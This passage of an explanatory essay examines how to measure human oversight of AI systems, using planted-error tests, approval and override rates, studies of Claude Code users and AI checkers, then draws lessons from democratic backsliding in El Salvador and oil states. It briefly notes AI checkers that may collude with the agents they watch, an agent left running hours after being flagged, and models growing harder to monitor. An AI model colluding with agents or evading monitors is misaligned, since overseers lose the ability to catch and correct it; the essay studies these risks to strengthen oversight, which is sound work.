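A withdrawal drill tests officials with the AI switched off. For the rest of the year the AI is on, and tenants depend on somebody noticing its mistakes. The invented country's law might require an official to sign every flat allocation and allow her to refuse, which gives her formal authority over the system. But she may have very little oversight capacity, which is the ability of human reviewers to notice errors and to stop or change what a system does.

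Suppose a housing officer has 400 allotments to sign in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds. Her screen shows the system's summary instead of the tenant's file, and she has never allotted a flat by hand. If she refuses one, she has to write a page of reasons and explain to her manager why the office missed its target. She has full legal authority to refuse, but lacks the time, information, skill and standing to use it.

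*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out similar conditions. An effective overseer needs the power to change what happens, enough understanding of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. An overseer who lacks any one of these is ineffective, so a ministry can't make up for unreadable files by giving officials more powers.

Oversight capacity also has to keep up with the amount of work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. AI can widen the gap by producing more work to check, or narrow it by keeping detailed logs and freeing people from routine tasks. Organisations may also leave capacity unused to save money or through negligence.

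Inside AI companies, AI systems now do far more work than people read. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that automated monitors on Anthropic's most-used internal platform flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and that people read about 50. Since the monitors flag only one or two records in every thousand, people read between one in a million and one in two million of all records. Most of the unread records are probably harmless, but human oversight now depends almost entirely on the monitors picking out the 50 records that most need review.

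### What the usual figures leave open

The override rate is the share of an AI system's decisions that reviewers reject or change. If reviewers never reject a correct decision, it equals the system's error rate multiplied by the share of errors they catch. It could therefore fall from 5 per cent to 2 per cent because the AI got better or because reviewers paid less attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviewers also disagree less with the AI as its work becomes more complex, which would point to inattention.

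These rates are hard to interpret, and Claude Code is an example. This AI agent from Anthropic carries out coding tasks in many steps, and in manual mode it asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests but reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans. Anthropic thinks many users approve requests by reflex. That is plausible, but most commands are probably harmless, and a careful user would approve those too. Users may also reject a plan that contains no error because they prefer a different one.

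Review time per decision is just as ambiguous, because practised reviewers and bored ones both work fast. A better display can also shorten reviews without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

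*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* summarises Anthropic data in which about 20 per cent of new users' sessions ran with full automatic approval, rising to over 40 per cent as users gained experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They may have stopped checking each step and started watching for trouble, which can be a sensible way to supervise. Part of the rise in automatic approval may also come from users changing a default setting that never suited them, according to the text reprinted in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

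The 97 per cent approval rate also leaves out actions that no person was asked to approve. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests altogether.

The online post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes another indicator, which is whether people can predict what a system will do. Officials could write down the decision they expect before they see the system's. Those who usually predict correctly are better able to notice when the system does something odd. But if the system grants 90 per cent of transfer requests, an official who always writes "granted" will be right 90 per cent of the time without understanding how it decides. People may also fail to predict a system because it makes better decisions than they do, or succeed because they have come to share its mistakes.

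### Planting errors in ordinary work

A planted-error test can show whether reviewers are catching fewer errors because the AI has improved or because they are inattentive. The tester inserts known errors into reviewers' ordinary work and counts how many they catch. Pistillo and colleagues describe two precedents in the United States. Airport security officials project fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose results are known to the tester but not to them.

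Suppose the officials who check housing allotments approve 98 per cent of them. The ministry plants 50 errors, such as a fourth-floor flat without a lift for a man who uses a wheelchair. The officials catch 20, or 40 per cent. With so few planted errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 28 to 54 per cent. The ministry would need to plant about 370 errors to narrow it to five points either side. But even at the top of the interval, officials miss nearly half of such errors, which the approval rate could not have shown.

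The test also gives an estimate of how many real errors get through. If the 2 per cent of allotments that officials reject are all wrong, and they catch real errors as often as planted ones, the share of all allotments that are wrong is

2% / 0.40 = 5%.

Officials catch two-fifths of these errors and approve the rest, so 3 per cent of all allotments are errors that reach tenants. Suppose that a year earlier they had rejected 5 per cent of allotments and caught 40 of the 50 planted errors. The table compares that year's figures with those expected under two possible explanations for the fall in the override rate.

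| | Last year | This year, if the AI improved | This year, if reviewers got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allotments rejected | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Planted errors caught | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| Allotments that are wrong (estimate) | 6.25% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Wrong allotments that officials approve | 1.25% | 0.5% | 3% |

If officials still catch 80 per cent of planted errors, fewer mistakes are reaching tenants than last year, because the AI has improved slightly. If they now catch only 40 per cent, more than twice as many are getting through.

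Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid professional testers who worked with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time. They refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, though the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been those who click quickly.

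The testers had no projects of their own to lose, so people may be more careful in their real work. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more alert, although they didn't know what the study was measuring. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace most permission requests with an automatic check. Even so, 13.6 per cent is low enough that human approval of this kind looks like weak protection.

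Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers who work behind AI companies' own monitors. They quote Anthropic's statement that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of its human review step and report that OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

### Counting false alarms

A reviewer who rejected every allotment would catch every planted error, so the tester also has to count false alarms, the correct decisions that reviewers reject. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend a standard measure of sensitivity:

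d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct cases rejected).

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. It is 0 for 50 per cent, positive for larger shares and negative for smaller ones. Reviewers who can't tell errors from correct work reject both equally often, so they score 0.

Suppose a northern housing office catches 40 per cent of planted errors and rejects 1 per cent of correct allotments, while a southern office catches 70 per cent and rejects 20 per cent. The northern officials are better at telling errors from correct allotments, scoring 2.07 against 1.37, but are more reluctant to refuse an allotment. Making refusal easier might help them more than training would. Gan and Gan calculate that reviewers who catch 50 per cent of errors while rejecting 5 per cent of correct cases would catch 79 per cent with the same skill if they were willing to reject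 20 per cent of correct cases.

False alarms also change the estimate of real errors, which becomes

share of decisions that are wrong = (r − f) / (h − f),

where r is the share of all decisions that reviewers reject, f is the share of correct ones they reject, and h is the share of errors they catch. In the earlier example r was 2 per cent and h was 40 per cent. If f is 1 per cent instead of zero, only about 2.6 per cent of allotments are wrong, because about half of the rejections were false alarms. The tester therefore needs plenty of cases known to be correct. In Gan and Gan's example, a test with 100 errors and 100 correct cases leaves a standard error of about 0.25 in d′, which falls to 0.16 with 400 correct cases.

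### Errors nobody thought to plant

A commenter on the post about measuring disempowerment objected that such tests concentrate on failures that people expect and can easily construct. A test with 50 unsuitable flats could not reveal that a system was slowly moving families with children to the edge of the city, because each allotment would look reasonable. The kind of error also affects whether AI reviewers catch it. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions of information the paper should have contained.

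Testers can reduce this problem by copying real past failures and asking outsiders to invent new ones. Auditing a random sample of approved decisions, like the audits of unappealed ones, can also uncover errors that nobody imagined. This is slower because, at the rates in the example, experts would have to re-examine 1,000 approved allotments to find about 30 errors. To detect gradual drift, they would have to compare whole groups of decisions over time.

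The same commenter pointed out that planted errors don't test institutional incentives. Overseers may recognise a failure but do nothing for fear of legal liability, or respond too slowly. The tester should therefore follow each planted error until somebody corrects it. Pistillo and colleagues cite an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but nobody stopped the agent for another two and a half hours. They also warn that a surge of flags could overwhelm reviewers. At 50 cases a week, a backlog of 5,000 would take nearly two years to clear, although a company would presumably work faster in an emergency.

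Some planted errors should be awkward to report. The ministry could plant two sets of equally obvious errors, one that officials can correct with a click and one whose correction would delay a minister's announcement. If officials correct 80 per cent of the easy set and 30 per cent of the awkward set, they can see the errors but lack the standing to act on the awkward ones.

Reviewers may also do better in these tests than in everyday work. People are more careful when they suspect a test, and planting errors makes errors more common than usual, which may keep reviewers alert. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge individual staff. Reviewers would then have a reason to learn what planted errors look like and neglect other errors. Publishing results only for whole offices would reduce that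 incentive.

### How people supervise AI agents

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated aid too much, so that people follow its wrong advice and miss problems it fails to flag. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that automation bias affected experts as well as novices and that training and instructions had not prevented it.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in ways that didn't show. People often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, which suggests that a reviewer's confidence is a poor substitute for testing the work. Some ran only generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, and others saw evidence of a defect but misread it.

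Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the same large technology company. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned with it, watched it run and reviewed the finished work. Some, however, took a shortcut and treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This is reasonable when the tests are good and time is short, but the developer then misses any error that the tests don't cover.

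Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes may not review its other actions as closely. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a command or reading a sensitive file, without close review. Among the other developers, 67 per cent did so, a difference that chance could explain. Such actions can delete data or expose passwords without leaving any trace in the code.

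Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Of those who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of the rest. The association remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. The data are self-reports from volunteers, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete and suspicious ones. The survey can't show whether the developers who approved actions without close review let more harm through.

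In the same survey, 83 per cent said agents had reduced their workload, and 72 per cent said agents made coding more enjoyable. Yet 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code, and 63 per cent found at least half of the listed supervision activities very or extremely demanding. An employer who asked only about workload and enjoyment would have concluded that everything was going well.

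### Does overseeing wear out the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An overseer who mostly watches and approves gets less practice at doing the work, loses track of what the system is doing, and becomes worse at stepping in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, when she argued that the more a machine can do, the less prepared its operator is for the rare times it fails.

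They also describe a feedback loop that could make things worse. Tired overseers approve more readily, and training on their approval may favour confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which are harder to scrutinise. A tester could check for this by giving one group of alert reviewers both old and new outputs with equally serious errors. If the reviewers caught fewer errors in the new outputs, the system's presentation would probably be part of the cause.

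The argument is plausible but not yet proved. It draws on automation research in several fields, self-reports and early studies of AI. The colonoscopy trials show how hard it is to separate lost skill from other explanations. Critics might say that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while keeping track of a long plan. Experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often, which gives the critics a little support because it suggests that some people learn when to step in. Testing the same overseers with planted errors repeatedly over several years would provide better evidence for either side.

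Oversight may also become harder even if human overseers lose none of their skill. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, found that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor.

### When another AI does the checking

Companies increasingly use AI to check AI. In Anthropic's test, the automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6 per cent. In Litvak's study, the best AI reviewer caught 71 of the 100 planted errors and all the systems together caught 93, though Litvak did not measure false alarms. Rejecting AI checks to preserve human control would let many more errors through.

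Human reviewers could still help if they notice errors that the AI misses. Developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) passed much of their reviewing to other agents and then looked at the result themselves, because "agents and humans catch different types of errors". In Anthropic's data, however, testers refused only 6 (about 5 per cent) of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic check let through, compared with about 15 per cent of those it blocked. Requiring approval from both the check and the testers would have reduced the share of dangerous commands that got through only from 11.0 to 10.4 per cent.

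AI checkers can also share blind spots with the agents they watch, or even collude with them, as Pistillo and colleagues note.

A good checker may also erode the skills of the human reviewers who back it up. Gan and Gan model an organisation that decides how much to spend on keeping its reviewers in practice. A better checker leaves fewer errors for skilled reviewers to catch while it is working, so their skill seems less worth paying for. In the simulation, an organisation with a mediocre checker detects 86.8 per cent of errors in normal times and 75 per cent when the checker first fails. With an excellent checker, it detects 99.3 per cent in normal times but only 21.5 per cent when the checker first fails.

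These figures come from a model with assumed costs, not from a real organisation. In the model, the organisation with the excellent checker also misses fewer errors over the long run, 8.8 per cent compared with 15 per cent, and regains most of its lost ability within ten periods. That would be a good trade-off if the errors were spelling mistakes, but a bad one if errors during the failure could do irreversible harm or an attacker could choose when the checker failed.

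AI assistance restores human oversight capacity to the extent that people can still judge the checker and act without it. Where they can't, it moves their dependence from the system to its checker. To tell which is happening, a tester can give the same planted errors to the people alone, the checker alone, and the people using the checker. In Gan and Gan's model, if the two draw on independent evidence and people use the checker's evidence fully,

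d′² (together) = d′² (people) + d′² (checker).

If officials score 1.5 alone and the checker scores 2.0, they should score 2.5 together, enough to catch about 80 per cent of errors with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent. A combined score of 2.1 would mean that the officials mostly notice the same errors as the checker or defer to it. If the officials' unaided score fell while the combined score held steady, that would be a sign of growing dependence, as in the yearly withdrawal drills.

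Some industries already require people to keep in practice. American nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter and take an operating test every year. Those who miss the shift requirement must complete 40 hours under supervision before they return. Gan and Gan suggest similar rules for people who check AI, with a minimum amount of unaided checking based on how many errors they need to catch. Such rules are only useful if somebody records the practice. In 2013 the American aviation regulator began encouraging airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, but three years later government auditors found that the regulator could not easily determine how often pilots did so.

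## What declining political institutions teach about warning signs

Even an official who catches every error can't protect the public if the government can replace her with someone who never objects. Political scientists have long studied how rulers replace judges, legislators and civil servants with compliant ones. In some of these cases, people lost control over their government while still approving of it, so we can check which signs an observer could have noticed in time.

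### Decay by legal steps

In *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968), the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that political decay sets in when people make new demands on a state faster than its institutions can develop to handle them. He judged an institution's strength partly by its autonomy, meaning whether it did more than serve one leader or group. The decay he described was usually easy to see because it brought riots and coups. Francis Fukuyama's *Political Order and Political Decay* (2014) described two less visible causes. Institutions fail to adapt when conditions change, and insiders capture them to benefit their families and allies.

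*On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) shows that coups and blatant election fraud have become rarer since the Cold War, while what Bermeo calls executive aggrandizement has become more common. An elected leader weakens the checks on their own power one at a time, through laws, referendums and votes in parliament, and can present each step as the will of the voters. In Turkey, a 2010 referendum let the president name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister more power over the body that supervises judges, and within six months more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts.

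Ecuador came closer to relative disempowerment. Under President Rafael Correa, poverty and inequality fell by unprecedented amounts, and 82 per cent of voters backed his plan for an assembly to write a new constitution. The assembly sent the elected congress into permanent recess and took over its work. New rules on parties, districts and seats then severely weakened the opposition, and in 2015 the legislature voted to end presidential term limits. Welfare measures would have shown the gains but not the loss of political control. That loss was not permanent, since Ecuadorians voted to restore term limits in 2018, after Correa had left office.

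### Why institutions outlast their function

A leader who has gained control of a court has good reasons to keep it. Abolishing it would alarm foreign lenders and give opponents a cause, while keeping it can make the leader's decisions look lawful. The Roman Senate likewise kept meeting for centuries under the emperors. An observer who checked only whether a court exists, sits and issues rulings would not notice that it had lost its independence.

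A better check is whether the court can rule against the government and whether the government then obeys. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks experts how far the executive complies with court rulings and how far judges can act independently, according to Our World in Data's *Judicial constraints on the executive index* (2026). Both questions are necessary because a government may ignore independent judges, or obey every ruling from judges it has chosen.

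Kulveit and colleagues expect the same separation of form and function in states that run on AI, as with the invented country's elections.

### El Salvador under Bukele

Nayib Bukele became president of El Salvador in June 2019, when it had one of the world's highest murder rates. In 2020 he ordered soldiers to briefly occupy the legislative chamber after members voted down his police funding bill. *Weakening Checks and Balances in El Salvador* (Glass, 2022) reports that this significantly reduced the legislature's ability to investigate the government, and that Bukele also defied several Supreme Court rulings.

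Bukele's party won two-thirds of the seats in El Salvador's assembly in February 2021. On 1 May, the day it first met, the new assembly removed the attorney general and all five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber, whose rulings Bukele had publicly defied, according to Civicus Monitor's *Democratic backslide in El Salvador deepens* (2021). *Bukele v. the Rule of Law* (2025), a case study, describes an earlier warning sign that day, when Claudia Ortiz, a newly elected member, could not get into the meeting to prepare the session.

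Freedom House's *El Salvador* explains that in September 2021 the replacement judges ruled that a president could serve two terms in a row, which the constitution forbade. In March 2022, after gangs murdered 87 people in three days, the government declared a state of exception suspending some constitutional rights, which it has renewed ever since. Bukele won re-election in February 2024 with about 83 per cent of the vote.

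The table shows public opinion and safety alongside these events. The approval figures are the last CID Gallup readings of each year, from El Salvador Info's *Nayib Bukele Approval Rate*. Satisfaction with democracy comes from Latinobarómetro, a regional poll, and the murder rates are official figures, mostly rounded. The "voice" column is the World Bank's score for voice and accountability, which runs from about −2.5 to 2.5. It reflects outside observers' views of how freely citizens can speak and choose their government. HistorySaid's *El Salvador Voice and Accountability 2020s* republishes the scores.

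| Year | Approve of Bukele | Satisfied with democracy | Murders per 100,000 | Voice | Change in institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | – | 11% | 51 | – | – |
| 2019 | – | – | 36 | 0.12 | Bukele takes office |
| 2020 | 89% | – | 20 | 0.07 | Soldiers enter the legislature |
| 2021 | 87% | – | 18 | −0.06 | Assembly replaces judges and attorney general |
| 2022 | 86% | – | 8 | −0.37 | State of exception begins |
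| 2023 | 92% | 64% | 2.4 | −0.47 | – |
| 2024 | 89–91% | 62% | 1.9 | – | Bukele wins a second term |
| 2025 | 90% | – | 1.4 | −0.79 | Assembly abolishes term limits |

Approval was not a useful warning sign because it stayed high throughout. It was 93 per cent in June 2020, after soldiers had entered the chamber, and between 83 and 94 per cent in every later CID Gallup reading up to March 2026. The earliest signs were the soldiers entering the chamber and the defied rulings, both of which came before the assembly removed the judges. The World Bank score slipped slightly in 2020 and 2021, but its largest single-year fall came in 2022, after the independent judges had gone. The state of exception probably accounts for part of that fall.

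The written rule changed last. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* (2026) explains that until January 2025 a constitutional amendment needed the approval of two successive legislatures. The assembly then gave itself the power to amend the constitution in a single session, and in July it allowed indefinite re-election. Anyone relying on the constitution's text would still have seen a ban on a second consecutive term until that July, almost four years after the court stopped enforcing it.

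V-Dem's experts date the decline much earlier. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes the fall in El Salvador's score between 2019 and 2021 as comparable almost only to those in military coups. But V-Dem recalculates all past scores in every edition, so its current data may show an earlier or steeper fall than a reader could have seen at the time.

### A court that people trust more and can use less

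By January 2025, El Salvador's Supreme Court had still not ruled on whether the state of exception was legal or answered tens of thousands of petitions from detainees. *BTI 2026 Country Report El Salvador* (2026), published by Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation that rates governments, gives separation of powers and judicial independence 3 out of 10 each. Yet 51 per cent of Salvadorans expressed confidence in the judiciary in 2024, one of the highest figures in Latin America.

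Perceived control seems to have risen as well. After 2018, the share of people who thought that powerful groups had captured the state fell by 68 percentage points, according to CEPAL, the UN's economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean. Respondents may have been right about the groups they had in mind, since the two old parties had serious corruption scandals and have almost disappeared. But the answers don't show whether citizens could stop the party that replaced those parties.

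The question about satisfaction with democracy is even harder to interpret. El Salvador in English's *El Salvador Tops Latin America's Democracy Satisfaction Ranking* (2023) reports that 64 per cent of Salvadorans were satisfied in 2023, the highest share among 18 countries. The following year, a survey by a Salvadoran university institute found that 42.1 per cent of people did not know what democracy was and only 9.6 per cent linked it directly to voting and choosing leaders, according to El Salvador Now's *42 out of 100 Salvadorans do not know what democracy is* (2024). Many people may have meant that they were satisfied with the government, or with being able to walk home safely.

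Safety can also affect scores meant to measure institutions. El Salvador's rule-of-law score rose from −0.87 in 2021 to −0.37 in 2023, just after the assembly had replaced the judges, according to HistorySaid's *El Salvador Average Rule of Law 1996-2025*. If the score is built like the World Bank's measure, it combines the quality of the courts with the likelihood of crime, so a large enough fall in murders would outweigh a captured court. By contrast, an American think tank's index of judicial effectiveness gave the country 15.3 out of 100 in 2026, according to El Faro, a Salvadoran news outlet. An observer looking for lost control should therefore check what a score includes before relying on it.

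### Did Salvadorans choose security?

Many Salvadorans would say that they knew what they were giving up and thought it was worth it. In 2024, 62 per cent told Latinobarómetro that they would accept a non-democratic government if it solved problems, and 49 per cent thought it acceptable to ignore laws and institutions to solve them. Salvadorans also gained a kind of control. Gangs had ruled many neighbourhoods, and a shopkeeper who no longer answers to one has more say over her own life, even if she has less say over the state. A measure of people's control that left out this gain would be biased against Bukele.

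But 79 per cent of respondents in the same survey agreed that democracy was still the best system despite its flaws. A vote for security in 2021 or 2024 also doesn't show that people wanted to give up the means of changing their minds. An essay on Democratic Erosion (2026), a site that publishes students' work, argues that calling this a fair trade assumes citizens can reverse it later, which the end of term limits and the capture of the courts make much harder. Elections still take place, so Salvadorans might yet vote Bukele out if he became unpopular, but he hasn't faced an election while unpopular.

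Not everyone harmed by El Salvador's state of exception had agreed to it. By official figures, 8,000 of the people detained were innocent. The detainees lost basic freedoms, which is absolute disempowerment, but approval ratings could hardly reflect this because they numbered about 84,000 in a country of 6.3 million. Even if pollsters had reached all of them and every one had disapproved, national approval would have fallen by only one or two percentage points.

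A survey could separate support for the policy from consent to making it permanent by asking people whether they approve of the crackdown and whether a future court or legislature should be able to end it. Someone who answers yes to both wants security but also wants to keep the power to reconsider.

### When people may hide their answers

All this assumes that people answer pollsters honestly. Bertelsmann Stiftung warns that Salvadoran polls are "not entirely reliable", and El Salvador Now's *Latinobarometer* (2023) reports that 61 per cent of Salvadorans feared expressing their opinions. Bukele's approval may still be real. He won 83 per cent of the vote in a secret ballot, though turnout was only 53 per cent and observers noted irregularities.

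Researchers have studied the problem most closely in China. *Understanding CCP Resilience*, a 2020 Harvard report by Edward Cunningham, Tony Saich and Jesse Turiel, drew on eight rounds of face-to-face interviews with more than 31,000 people. Satisfaction with the central government rose from about 86 per cent in 2003 to about 93 per cent in 2016. People were much less satisfied with local governments, which suggests that they weren't too frightened to criticise at least some officials, although criticising a township office is safer than criticising Beijing.

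A list experiment lets people give a sensitive answer without revealing it. Researchers randomly split respondents into two groups. One group sees, say, three harmless statements, and each person reports only how many they agree with. The other group sees the same three plus the sensitive one, such as "I support the Communist Party". If the averages are 1.90 and 2.55, then about

2.55 − 1.90 = 65%

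of people agree with the sensitive statement, although the researchers can't tell which people they are.

Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used this method in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). Support for the party exceeded 90 per cent when they asked directly, but was between 50 and 70 per cent in the list experiments. They regard the lower figures as an upper limit on true support, because some people may have hidden their views even in these experiments. An earlier study by Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg found a gap of about 25 percentage points.

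The method has its own weaknesses. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, compared with two for a direct question to all 2,000. People also tend to undercount when a list is longer, which lowers the estimate even if nobody is hiding anything. Timothy Frye and colleagues warned about this after using list experiments to study Vladimir Putin's popularity in Russia. Researchers can check for undercounting by adding a harmless fourth statement whose true level of support they know.

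The Chinese evidence shows that direct questions overstate support, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Asking both kinds of question every few years would be more useful than comparing them once, because a widening gap would suggest growing fear. Neither method measures control, however. Even if 65 per cent of people truly support the party, that doesn't show whether they could remove it if they stopped supporting it.

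### States that live on oil

El Salvador has little natural wealth and its government still had to tax its citizens, so citizens were not protected just because the government depended on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues' comparison with oil states concerns governments that don't depend on taxpayers even that much. In theory, a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue, can tax lightly and buy the loyalty of elites and the army, so it has less need to answer to anyone else. Gulf citizens' high satisfaction with state jobs fits this theory.

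Michael Ross tested the theory in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for income and other differences, and this also held outside the Middle East. He found some support for three explanations: oil money let governments keep taxes low and spending high, it paid for security forces, and it brought growth without moving people into the kinds of work that had helped citizens elsewhere to organise.

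Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil states differ from other countries in many ways besides oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, might have been a monarchy even without oil. They followed individual countries over time, in some cases from 1800, to see whether each became less democratic as it came to rely more on oil and minerals. They found no such general effect, and in some tests they found the opposite.

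Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in 2014 and argued that the long period had hidden a change. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took over the industry, after which oil wealth did make a move to democracy less likely. Kevin Tsui had studied oil discoveries, whose size depends more on geology than on politics. He estimated that finding 100 billion barrels leaves a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its expected path after thirty years. Markus Brückner and colleagues, however, found that economic growth due to higher oil prices was followed by more democracy.

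There is fairly good evidence that oil has helped autocracies survive since the 1970s, but much less that it turns established democracies into autocracies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This limits the comparison with AI, because many of the countries likely to earn the most from AI already hold competitive elections.

Given Andersen and Ross's finding, it also matters who receives the profits from AI. Private companies own most of the leading AI systems, as foreign companies once owned the oil. A government that taxed these companies could come to depend less on its citizens but more on the companies, whose profits, unlike oil fields, can be moved abroad.

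In another respect, the risk may be greater than the evidence from oil states suggests. These states still need human soldiers and clerks, whose work AI may also take over. Every existing state needs its citizens as taxpayers, staff or both, so this evidence can't show what would happen if a state needed them as neither.

### Expert ratings or things anyone can count

Most evidence of democratic decline comes from experts' judgments. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng questioned how far to trust those judgments and used indicators that leave less room for opinion, such as whether ruling parties lose elections, whether leaders evade term limits, and how many journalists governments jail. These indicators showed little worldwide decline over the previous decade. Little and Meng suggested that experts might have become gloomier, perhaps because they kept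 reading that democracy was in trouble. They did not deny that some countries had declined.

Carl Henrik Knutsen and other members of the V-Dem project replied that the countable indicators cover only a small part of democracy, and that choosing and coding them takes judgment too. They also checked whether their experts had become harsher over time and found little evidence of it.

El Salvador illustrates each side's concern. The governing party lost the 2019 presidential election, which counts as a good sign on Little and Meng's first indicator. The next presidential election was in 2024, so that indicator could not have registered the capture of the court in 2021. Nord and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the United States. They rate elections as largely unaffected in 2025 but estimate that the legislature's constraints on the president fell by a third in one year, a change that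 counting elections would not reveal.

Experts also disagree. *Democracy in Latin America and the Caribbean* (Davis-Castro, 2026), a report for the US Congress, compares four indices. In Freedom House's ratings for 2025, El Salvador had the largest fall in the Americas for the second year running, from 47 to 42 out of 100. The Economist Intelligence Unit found the steepest fall in Latin America and the Caribbean in Colombia. Differences in method explain some of the disagreement, but Davis-Castro also mentions subjective assessments.

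One way to limit the problem is to avoid a single score. International IDEA's *The Global State of Democracy Indices Methodology* (2026) describes a system that combines 155 indicators, some from experts and some from observation, into separate indices, so a gain in one area can't hide a loss in another. Most of the indices have a stated margin of uncertainty. The other way is to count events closer to what a court or legislature is for, such as rulings against the government, and have experts interpret them.

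### Warning signs that could have been counted

The first lesson is to record a power when someone gains it, even if they haven't used it yet. El Salvador's assembly gained the power to amend the constitution on its own in January 2025 and used it to end term limits six months later. That year the country also abolished a constitutional guarantee, dating from 1983, that the courts would receive at least 6 per cent of public funds (El Salvador Now, *Without the 6%*, 2025). A government that can cut a court's funding has influence over its judges even when it cuts nothing. For an AI system, the equivalent record would list who can change its instructions, whose consent they need, and who can dismiss the people who check it.

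Observers should count contested cases separately, because most of a court's work doesn't matter to those in power. Suppose a court decides 1,000 cases a year involving the government and rules against it in 300. Ministers care a great deal about 50 of the 1,000 cases, and lose 20 of those. After they replace the senior judges, they lose only one of the 50, and nothing else changes. The overall share of rulings against the government falls from 30 to 28.1 per cent, which looks like chance, but the share in contested cases falls from 40 to 2 per cent. Observers should choose the contested cases before the rulings, perhaps from ministers' public statements, and should also count cases that the court never decides. Otherwise the figures would omit the Salvadoran detainees' unanswered petitions.

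The third sign is the removal of officials who say no to the government, which a neutral rule can disguise. In August 2021 the Salvadoran legislature made judges retire at 60, which affected more than 200 of the 700 then serving. If judges normally served for 35 years, about 20 would retire in an ordinary year, so the law forced roughly ten years' worth of retirements at once and let the captured Supreme Court choose the successors. Where removals are more gradual, an observer can compare how often officials who have ruled against the government lose their posts with how often other officials do. If 30 per cent of the first group lose their posts within two years and only 10 per cent of the second, judges will conclude that ruling against the government puts their jobs at risk, whatever reasons the government gives.

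Automation could make this last sign disappear. Kulveit and colleagues point out that when owners successfully control their AI systems, the systems don't challenge authority out of personal conviction, as some officials do. A ministry that replaced 300 such officials with software as they retired would never have to dismiss anyone for refusing an order. So an observer would also have to count the posts whose holders can refuse an order, and note each one the ministry leaves unfilled.

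## Indicators for the economy, culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for whole societies, covering the economy, culture and the state. Their scope is wider than that of counting the posts whose holders can refuse an order, which would track one kind of loss in one ministry. Official data are missing for most of the proposed indicators, but *Tracking AI Influence*, a public website, gathers some of the available figures. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) find no widely accepted metrics for the erosion of human decision-making.

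### AI's share of GDP

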